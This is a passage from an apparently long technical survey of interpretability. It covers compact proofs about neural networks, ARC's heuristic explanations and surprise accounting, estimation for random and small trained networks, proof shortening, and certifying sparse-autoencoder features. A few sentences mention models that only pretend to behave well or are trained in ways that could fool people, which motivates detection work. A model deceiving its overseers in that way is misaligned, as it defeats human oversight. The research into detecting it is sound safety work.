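Filan asked why checking pairs was enough, when three or five features might interact strangely. Gross replied that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. With 1,536 features, there are about 600 million groups of three. One could also skip the pairs and treat every feature as the strongest wherever it is active. With 100 active features, that would add 99 errors at full size, and he expected the resulting bounds to be horrendous. Pairs are the smallest groups that let a proof use the fact that one feature dominates. He would move to groups of three or four only where measurements of the network show that more features interact.

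The paper derives its measure of interaction from this error term. At a given neuron and token, if i is the dominant feature and j is another active feature,

interaction(i, j) = (size of the neuron's output weights) × |contribution of j to the neuron's input| / N

where N is the typical size of the activations in that layer. For a single neuron and token, the time to calculate this grows only in proportion to the number of features, because the dominant feature is already known. The square comes in when a proof has to cover every pair that could occur.

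### How far the crosscoder proof gets

In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts on average for only 30 percent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. A stronger penalty raised it to 92 percent but increased the reconstruction error by about 25 percent.

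The study then tested how much fidelity the dominant features preserve on their own. Fidelity is 1 if the model predicts text as well with the crosscoder's reconstruction as with its own activations, and 0 if it does no better than with the layer's features set to zero. In the second of four layers, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 10 percent of the fidelity for an ordinary crosscoder and 63 percent for one with a moderate penalty. But with a penalty five times as strong, even the complete set of features reached only half the fidelity of an ordinary crosscoder.

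By contrast, a crosscoder for modular addition failed to reconstruct well once the dominant feature's share passed 60 percent. The paper attributes this to each neuron in the network needing both a sine and a cosine component, neither of which can replace the other. Having one dominant feature per neuron is therefore a property of some networks. A proof can exploit it where it exists, but training a different crosscoder cannot create it in a network that computes differently.

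Even without the penalty, fidelity with all features present fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The description is therefore poorest near the output, where the proof would get its estimate of the network's loss.

The result is still some way from a formal proof. The bounds are not vacuous for a single MLP layer, but according to the paper, the method probably won't give a useful bound for a whole model. The paper gives an explicit error term only for MLP layers. For attention, it splits the scores into contributions from pairs of features and finds that few pairs matter much, but it does not fully treat the OV circuit. It also does not yet cover layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers, in any detail.

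The measurements also differ from what a proof needs. They are mostly averages over thousands of tokens, whereas a bound has to allow for the worst case. The study also finds the dominant feature by looking at each token separately, but a short proof would have to know which feature dominates without doing so. The paper suggests this might be possible because the same features tend to dominate on many tokens.

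In the argument, each feature is a vector with a strength. The study used GPT-4o, a language model, to write a short description of each feature, such as "The comma after the phrase 'Once upon a time'". These descriptions don't appear in the inequality or the interaction measure, so shuffling them would not change any of the numbers. The paper's list gives no explanation for feature 1161, but that feature also has a vector and would enter the proof in the same way as the others.

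To check whether the penalty had made the features harder to interpret, GPT-4o used the descriptions to predict which tokens would activate a feature. For a crosscoder with a strong penalty, it recognised 88 percent of the activating tokens and 92 percent of the non-activating tokens, compared with 90 and 91 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. The same penalty had raised the dominant feature's share from 30 to 80 percent, which made the features much better suited to a proof of this kind. They remained about as easy to describe as before, although scores this high left little room for improvement.

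## Explaining the same network without a proof

A proof built from crosscoder features has to bound every interaction that might hurt the network's performance, including those that play no part in how the network succeeds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts this is possible for a large network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), a post that accompanied the study of networks that find a maximum, proposes a kind of explanation that estimates a network's accuracy without guaranteeing it.

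ARC agrees with Gross and colleagues that shorter proofs explain more. It calls their results a clear demonstration of this, though they themselves call the correlation only "suggestive". But ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof has to cover the worst case for every incidental interaction.

### Assuming a lack of structure

It is hard to prove that something has no structure. The decimal digits of π look random, and zeros seem to make up a tenth of them, but nobody has proved it. A proof would have to rule out every pattern that could make zeros more or less common. The share of zeros is still easy to estimate without a proof. We know of no reason why zero should differ from the other nine digits, so the best guess is one in ten.

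ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It assumes by default that there is no structure, and gives a best guess based on any structure someone has pointed out. For example, the guess would change if someone found a pattern in the digits of π that produces extra zeros.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe a key ingredient of such reasoning, the default estimate

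E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

for two quantities whose relation nobody knows. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. By default, both are 1 a quarter of the time. If someone then points out that Y is always the opposite of X, the estimate drops to zero.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. ARC's example is a circuit in an image-recognition network, in which an early curve detector feeds into a later one. To prove how the later neuron behaves, a researcher would have to show that no "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the signal. In practice, researchers assume there isn't one until somebody finds it.

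A heuristic explanation can mislead in a way that a proof cannot. Unnoticed structure can make the estimate too high, and nothing in the calculation will show the mistake. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching for structure thoroughly enough.

### An estimate for the network that finds a maximum

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, applied the idea to the network that Gross and colleagues studied. He estimated the network's soft accuracy, which is the average probability it gives to the right answer. Gross and colleagues instead counted each answer as right or wrong. Wu considered only inputs whose numbers are all different, which make up about 91 percent of all inputs for sequences of four drawn from 64 numbers.

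According to ARC, the explanation very roughly mirrors the cubic proof, but it approximates the error terms that the proof bounds. The earlier example of pessimal ablation shows the difference. If the right answer's logit leads a rival's by 5 and the unexplained part can move each logit by up to 3, a proof has to count the input as wrong. An estimate can instead treat the two shifts as independent and equally likely to take any value between −3 and 3. The rival then overtakes the right answer in 1 of 72 cases, so the input counts as 98.6 percent right.

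ARC reports that the estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds are, though the post gives no figures. Since the explanation relies on much the same structure as the cubic proof, most of this improvement probably came from treating the errors differently rather than from learning more about the network. If so, some of the looseness in the proven bounds comes from the strictness of proof rather than from a gap in understanding.

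### Surprise accounting

ARC grades heuristic explanations in bits of surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and an event with a chance of one in eight has 3. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts its free parameters, meaning how often something in it "worked out" for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who accepts the explanation. These quantities correspond to a proof's length and tightness. Unlike those, they share a unit, so one can add them, and a lower total means a better explanation.

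ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates, and both halves take the same eight inputs. A final OR gate combines their outputs. Some of the wires also have NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it seems to output TRUE for every input.

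Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could just as well have given FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits, one for each case a brute-force proof would check.

A person might first notice that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND. This takes 1 bit to specify, because there were two possibilities. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

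The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each of 15 wires in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that carry the inputs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Stating this takes 15 bits, one per pair. The halves therefore start with opposite signals, which have a correlation of −1. Each layer of gates halves the correlation, because gates of different types preserve it and gates of the same type, on average, destroy it. After three layers it is −0.125, and the final gate's chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls by 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 bits needed to state the pattern.

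Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates. This pattern and the pattern of NOT gates together make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
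|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Each of the 23 bits accounts for one fact about the circuit that could have been true or false. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC does not require explanations to be proofs. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, ARC would expect no better explanation than one that treats the output as random.

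The argument is shorter because one half of the network negates the other. A person can easily state and use this relation without knowing what either half computes, and there is probably nothing to know, because ARC chose the gates of the top half at random and then made a negated copy.

ARC also compares the total with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC later defined full understanding as such a match.

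The number of bits depends on what else one thinks the circuit could have been. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only because ARC considers two gate types, AND and OR. If a third type had been possible, identifying each gate would take log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the same explanation would total 27.7 bits instead of 23. ARC concedes that its choice of alternatives, or reference class, is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to formalising the method. It does not want to fix a single class for all explanations, and hopes to allow some explanations that combine several. The choice hardly matters here because the last explanation's total is so much lower than the others', but it could matter a great deal for a claim that an explanation has reached the lowest possible total.

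Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, which selects the shortest description of some data. But if the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, minimum description length selects a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. A heuristic explanation has to account for the original circuit, just as a compact proof has to establish that particular weights compute the maximum.

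### Explanations that nobody has to read

The method works the same way even if no person finds or understands the explanation. In ARC's 2024 plan, researchers set up a generic explanation with free parameters, like the choice between "same" and "different" for each pair of wires. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts these parameters to minimise the total surprise while the network is being trained. Software then uses the resulting explanation to check the network for unwanted behaviour.

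Such an explanation may include a lookup table. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a list of them may be the best account of its behaviour. Each entry adds to the explanation's total surprise, so an account of how the network generalises, if one exists, will have a lower total than the table. If no explanation has a lower total, ARC considers the table good enough.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is more explicit about readability. ARC expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures "far too complex to allow for a full human understanding". It imagines explanations written in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to produce an estimate. These explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC says it seeks full, algorithmic understanding, whereas almost all other interpretability research seeks partial, human understanding.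 It thus wants as much structural understanding as possible, whether or not that understanding is nameable.

### Matching random sampling

An explanation that nobody can read needs a test that doesn't depend on a reader's judgment. Since 2025, ARC has mostly asked whether the explanation helps estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

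Sampling works well for ordinary averages but badly for rare events. Suppose a program classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who knows the three conditions and knows they are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs. The saving comes from independence and doesn't depend on what the conditions are about.

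ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Let M be the network, x a random input, π the explanation and G an estimator. A first version of the principle requires

(G(M, π) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(x)]

where G may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs. The right-hand side is the squared error one would expect from a sample of that size. The length of π must be at most proportional to the number of weights.

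This version has a loophole, because π could just state the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, c, and requiring accurate estimates for randomly chosen values of c. The explanation then has to help with many values of c, and it is too short to list all the answers.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's Michael Winer (2026) gives the working rule that a mechanistic estimator never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, but a hundred test runs all return 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the hundred observed outputs and keep the default of 0 for every other input, so its estimate for n-bit inputs would be 100/2ⁿ. Only an explanation of why the network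 returns 1 could justify a higher estimate.

Some facts have no such explanation. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits that returns 1 about 49 percent of the time, where a simple argument predicts 50 percent. Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. In that case, the explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator should run the 1,024 combinations. Compact proofs also use a regularity to remove most of the cases and then enumerate the rest.

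The talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. That definition would not depend on whether a person understands the explanation.

### Networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate the average output of a particular random MLP over normally distributed inputs without running any input through it.

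Their algorithm describes the activations in each layer by cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and works through the network layer by layer. The effect of multiplying by a matrix on the cumulants is easy to calculate, but the activation functions require an approximation. For instance, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average after a ReLU is about 0.40. An algorithm that tracked only averages would get 0. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues choose a highest order, K, and ignore nearly all cumulants above that order.

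In a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for small enough errors, the best version of the algorithm is n times faster than sampling. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count floating-point operations, but in the current code a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the running time.

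The algorithm's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that a neuron's value exceeds 3, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. An estimate from that many samples does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed below 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times lower.

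The compact proofs had difficulty with random weights because a checker cannot rule out that small errors add up. This algorithm instead assumes that errors behave as they typically do. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues show that this works on average over random draws of the weights, though the error could still be large for an individual network. There is also no human concept for the algorithm to miss, since a network with random weights has not learned anything that a person could name.

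The good guarantees hold only for random networks. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one, the small network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured component plus a random one, but leave this to future work. ARC has launched a contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random MLPs.

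### Small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how much harder trained networks are to explain. It presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters and describes ARC's attempts to explain three that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These three are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Outcome of ARC's analysis |
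|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Full explanation, far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, probably a full explanation |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

The smallest network has two logits, and its answer depends on which is larger. The difference between them is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but they take different values in six regions of the input space. In four of the regions, the answer is right as long as a particular one of the two coefficients is larger. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The small mismatch implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

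ARC puts the total surprise at around 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in four regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. That total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling the analysis a full understanding. But the analysis mostly consists of checking the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC already needed approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

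In the 432-parameter network, ARC could explain in words what several neurons compute. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one. Another holds how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others use the largest number with one position left out, which helps find the second-largest. ARC extended this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99 percent accurate.

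But this did not give ARC an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The analysis covers only 5 of the 16 hidden neurons, most of the others have denser connections, and ARC has not dealt with the errors in its approximations. So researchers can name parts of a network, and even know one way to do its task, without a short argument about the network's accuracy. Naming parts may still help, because nobody has yet identified what the other 11 neurons do.

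ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one. It expects this to require a mainly algorithmic method. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

### Facts that come from the world

The tasks in ARC's collection have mathematical definitions, so an analysis of the weights could in principle explain a network's accuracy completely. But a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" is right because of who became president of the United States, and nobody could derive that from the weights. An explanation of the model has to treat such empirical regularities as given, like entries in a lookup table.

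It is hard to decide which facts an explanation can leave unexplained. An explanation that treats "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as a brute fact is useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well. But if too little can be left unexplained, the search for explanations could go on without end. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewards unified explanations might then spend its effort rediscovering a theory of gravity that the model has not learned.

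ARC hopes that a good enough score for explanations would settle these cases without anyone setting a boundary by hand, much as ordinary training determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from others. Nobody has yet built such a score. ARC's researchers accept that any realistic use of their methods on AI systems will have to deal with the problem.

Winer's partial answer is to let researchers learn about the world from samples, as long as they analyse the model mechanistically. For example, they can only find out how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework by measuring it. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world in this way. Researchers could therefore estimate the distribution of inputs from data and then calculate how the model behaves on it. This doesn't settle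 how to treat the regularities that the model absorbed in training, because they are facts about both the world and the weights.

The plan to build explanations during training is also at an early stage. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's structure could be hidden in its weights like this, studying the weights after training would be hopeless, which is one reason ARC wants to record the structure as it forms. Winer, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

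## Must the structure be something a human can name?

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not a person can read them. Gross and colleagues also want whoever writes a short proof to learn something about the network. Their claim that short proofs require understanding combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

- A short, tight proof exists only if the network has structure that a checker can exploit.
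- Whoever finds such a proof has grasped that structure.
- People can express the structure in human concepts.

### Whether short proofs need exploitable structure

Suppose a network works like a lookup table that stores a separate answer for each of the 16,777,216 sequences of four numbers. The general argument in a compact proof has to hold for every setting of the weights, so a checker who skips an entry must allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Each skipped entry lowers the guaranteed accuracy by the same small amount. For such a network, then, the best guarantee any proof can give rises in a straight line with the number of entries checked, from the null proof to brute force. A proof can do better only if something in the network connects its answers to different inputs.

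Trained networks have structure that arbitrary tables lack. The network that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,320 weights, which take up about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each. A table of all its answers would take about 100 million bits, nearly 400 times as much. But a short description does not guarantee a short proof. The program for a cryptographic hash function is short, yet nobody knows how to predict its outputs without running it.

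Very little structure can also be enough to shorten a proof. The singular-value limit on the product of four random matrices uses only the fact that none of them stretches any vector by much, which is true of almost all random matrices of that kind. So short, tight proofs need exploitable structure, but that structure may be only an upper limit on some quantity.

### What "understanding-complete" means

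Gross's remark to Filan that finding reasonably sized proofs is "understanding-complete" is about whoever finds a proof. Taken literally, the term implies that someone who could find short proofs about networks on demand could also solve any other problem of understanding networks by translating it into a search for a proof. Gross qualified the remark with "in some sense" and offered it as a reading of his results. Nobody has defined the class of problems or described the translation.

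The remark does not imply that the finder is a person or could put the understanding into words. Gross seems to assume neither, since he told Filan that he wants to be able to extract understanding from whatever proofs a powerful optimisation system produces. If a proof automatically gave its readers understanding, nobody would need to extract it. And if extracting it took as much research as studying the network directly, a machine that found short proofs would bring people no closer to understanding.

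Since search time does not count towards a proof's length, a short proof can also rest on numbers that nobody understands. Linear programming provides an example. Suppose a checker knows that

x + y ≤ 4 and x + 3y ≤ 6

and has to confirm that 3x + 5y ≤ 14. Doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives the result, so the proof consists of the multipliers 2 and 1. A larger problem might have 10,000 inequalities, and a solver would return 10,000 multipliers. The checker would still only have to multiply and add, even if nobody could explain why these particular numbers work.

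If a solver grasps the structure just by finding the right multipliers, then any successful search counts as understanding, and the claim that shortening proofs forces understanding implies nothing about people. If a person has to grasp the structure, the certificates that network verifiers produce are counterexamples, at least for properties such as local robustness. There is no such counterexample yet for accuracy over a whole range of inputs. People who had studied the networks designed all the short proofs with useful bounds described so far.

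### Machines that shorten mathematical proofs

Automated search has gone further in mathematics, where programs such as Lean can check formal proofs. Language models can now write Lean proofs of difficult theorems, but they are usually rewarded in training only for correctness, so their proofs tend to be long and convoluted. One model, Seed-Prover, wrote a 4,357-line proof for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, about sixteen times the length of an informal proof.

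Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to shorten such proofs. They started with 145,000 machine-written proofs and no human examples of simplification. The training repeats three steps:

1. The model proposes four shorter versions of each proof.
2. Lean discards the invalid ones, and the shortest valid version replaces the original.
3. The model trains on the cases in which the length fell by at least a fifth.

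The trained model shortens a new proof by generating many candidates, keeping the shortest valid one and repeating the process on it. The table gives the results, with length in Lean tokens. The first two rows cover standard collections of competition problems, and the IMO proofs come from Seed-Prover.

| Source of the proofs | Number | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
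|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
| IMO 2025 | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | about 50% |

In the first two collections, proofs were shortened by an average of 78 and 45 percent respectively, but the average length fell by less because longer proofs were harder to shorten.

A search guided only by a checker can therefore shorten proofs a great deal without any human insight into the theorems. However, Gu and colleagues report that the original proofs often contained superfluous steps, so some of the savings came from deleting them. That is very different from replacing 16.8 million runs of a network with a few tables, and the results do not show that the model can find shortcuts of that kind.

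Some of the shortened proofs also took much longer to check, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brief instruction that made Lean try every case. Such a proof has less text but counts as longer under the measure used for neural networks, which is the work of checking. When Gu and colleagues instead had the system minimise an estimate of Lean's computing effort, these short but slow proofs disappeared. The number of miniF2F proofs that became more than 10 percent faster to check rose from 114 to 138, while the proofs were slightly longer than before.

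Gu and colleagues want the shorter proofs to be easier to read, but they report no test with human readers. Their closest evidence is that another model did about 2 percent better on miniF2F after training on the shortened proofs than after training on the originals. Proofs that are slightly better for training a model may not be better for teaching people. For example, shortening can replace an argument with an instruction to try every case, which is easy to read but teaches the reader less about why the theorem is true.

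### A concept that shortens a proof

In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the logician George Boolos gave an example in which one idea makes an impossibly long proof short. It concerns a function f with three rules:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

Two further premises are that the number 1 has some property D, and that whenever x has D, so does x + 1. The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has D.

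The function grows extremely fast. From the rules, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The obvious proof starts at 1 and applies the last premise once for every number up to f(5, 5), so no one could write it out. Boolos showed that in standard first-order logic, which allows generalisations about numbers but not about collections of numbers, every derivation from these premises is far too long to write.

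In second-order logic, which can also generalise about collections, the proof takes about a page. A number counts as reachable if it belongs to every collection that contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x.

1. If x is reachable, so is f(1, x), because f(1, 1) is 2 and each further step adds 2.
2. Suppose f(n, x) is reachable for every reachable x. The same then holds for n + 1, because f(n + 1, 1) is 2 and each later value comes from applying f(n, ·) to the value before it.
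3. Four applications of the second step show that f(5, 5) is reachable.
4. The numbers with property D form a collection of the required kind, so f(5, 5) belongs to it.

(Boolos's premises do not state that the objects are ordinary whole numbers. Otherwise, it would be obvious that f(5, 5) is reachable.)

This example best supports the view that compressing proofs produces human-legible concepts, because an idea that a person can learn in a minute makes the proof enormously shorter. But it shows only that a good concept can shorten a proof, not that every short proof contains one. The multipliers from a solver suggest that some short proofs don't.

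A similar reduction in length is also hard to achieve in proofs about networks. Their general argument is already short and can use any mathematics, and nearly all the length comes from arithmetic on particular weights. A new concept shortens the proof only if it leads to a calculation that replaces a longer one. The ρ-sets in the networks for group multiplication led to such a calculation, but knowing that the OV circuit copies a token did not.

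### Compression and the person who uses it

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) concludes that explanations are only those compressions that help people understand. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is compression, and on that view even the solver's multipliers might seem to count as understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise his account as saying that people understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation that compresses the observations and lets them reproduce the data or predict new data. They object that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file.

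The objection is good, but the conclusion cannot define understanding, because it already uses the word. A defender of Wilkenfeld could also point out that a person with a zip file cannot reproduce its contents without a computer, so the computer has the compression, not the person. Similarly, the checking program can use regularity in a compact proof that a person may not be able to use.

This suggests a test that does not depend on names. A person understands a regularity to the extent that they can use it to answer questions the proof did not settle. The ρ-sets pass because researchers used them to explain why networks trained on the 120 reorderings of five objects learn one type of matrix more often than another, a question unrelated to the accuracy bound. A fluent description fails if it doesn't help anyone predict anything, and a list of 10,000 multipliers would probably fail too. A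 pattern known only as "feature 1161" passes if a researcher can predict when it will be active and what will follow.

### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. The strong version covers everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", while the weak version covers only most of the important behaviour.

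They compare the concepts a machine uses with those a person has. Some belong to both. Others belong only to the machine, including some that people could learn and "alien concepts" that nobody could effectively translate into human terms. If alien concepts are important to a network's behaviour, what interpretability can achieve is limited. The field can therefore succeed only if the weak principle holds.

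Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the principle and leave that to future work. They also don't define an explanatory complexity class or a way to measure "most" of the important behaviour. They do draw an analogy based on the work of the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and some intelligences might similarly be able to explain any other intelligence of their class.

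Simulating something is much easier than understanding it. A person with enough paper could carry out all the arithmetic in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. At one multiplication per second, using each weight once would take about four years, and the person would probably know no more about language models afterward. The strong principle also allows people sufficient time, memory devices and other aids, so it could be true of an explanation so long that nobody would ever read all of it.

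There is good evidence that people can learn concepts they now lack. Nobody working on group multiplication had the concept of a ρ-set until Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2024, but anyone can follow it given an example with three objects. The regularity existed before the concept that describes it, so requiring the structure in a proof to match an existing human concept is too strict. It matters more how many new concepts people would have to learn and how well these fit together. A proof that relied on 10,000 unrelated new concepts would in practice be as unreadable as the weights, but people could learn something from a proof that relied on just one.

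Whether people can name a structure also depends on who they are and what they want to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. In modular addition, for instance, people can describe the same structure as an integral or as a symmetry. Since both descriptions are good, the proof does not determine which concepts people use for the structure, though the structure is no less real.

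Even the strong principle would not make compact proofs legible, because it covers only what is important for a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Vaintrob's (2025) maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that a maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise. A proof has to account for that noise, so people might understand everything important about a network and still be unable to follow a short proof about it. A network could also rely on alien concepts and still have a short proof, since checking a proof requires no concepts.

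### Certified features with unstable labels

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how far one can trust the names that researchers currently give to parts of language models. It gives a method for certifying how closely an interpretable stand-in follows part of a network, and reports that current stand-ins follow it poorly. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that interpretation is impossible.

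The paper covers two kinds of stand-in. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations of a single layer as a sum of features, as a crosscoder does for several layers. A transcoder uses features to imitate an MLP. Another language model usually labels each feature, for both kinds, based on the inputs that activate it.

A stand-in is δ-equivalent to the network on a region of activations if, for every H in the region,

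largest coordinate of |H − SAE(H)| ≤ δ

for a sparse autoencoder, or

largest coordinate of |MLP(H) − TC(H)| ≤ δ

for a transcoder. This is a worst-case version of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate activations to match the network's at each layer.

The main proposition is that the method never certifies a false limit if the region is a box (a separate range for each coordinate), and that its computation grows as d²m, where d is the length of the network's internal vectors and m is the number of features. The computation for a straightforward calculation grows as dm². In GPT-2, d is 768 and the autoencoder has 24,576 features, so the method needs about 1/32 as much computation.

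The saving comes from the stand-in's design, which has a single layer of nonlinear functions between two matrices. The method bounds each function by straight lines, and can then combine the lines and both matrices into one 768 by 768 matrix. This works for any stand-in of the same design, whatever its features represent.

A feature among the 20 strongest is certain to stay among them throughout the box if fewer than 20 other features can reach the lowest value it takes there. Here too, the checker uses only the range of each feature's values, not the labels.

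Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia and paraphrased them in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before a chosen target word, and having a language model reword the sentence. For each sentence and layer, they built the smallest box containing the activations of all the paraphrases and searched it for the point at which the 20 strongest features changed most. They did this for stand-ins for five language models.

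With one-word changes, the average overlap across layers was equivalent to keeping 11 to 18 of the 20 features, depending on the stand-in. Full rewording reduced this to 5 to 14. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, only about 2 of the 20 remained.

These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary paraphrase changes the features, because a box also contains activations that perhaps no sentence produces. The paper's opening example changes "someone" to "somebody" in a request about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. All four biological features disappear from the eight strongest at a point that a numerical search found inside the box, but the example does not show that the reworded sentence itself produces the activations at that point.

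A change in features can also be correct. GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21 percent of the one-word paraphrases, so a stand-in that follows the network closely should sometimes change too. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and attribute part of the instability to the network.

They also retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer to reduce the worst-case error. This cut the certified limit on the error by about 90 percent and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. The limit was still about 50 per coordinate, although the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centres in any coordinate. For boxes that extended just 0.01, retraining raised the limit from about 11 to 30.

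The retrained autoencoder matched the network much more closely over the larger boxes, but Ladner and Althoff could still guarantee that only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest. They also describe the opposite case, a stand-in with the same features active on every input, whose labels would be perfectly stable but give no information about the network. Stable labels and a close match to the network are therefore separate properties, and only the match helps prove what the network computes.

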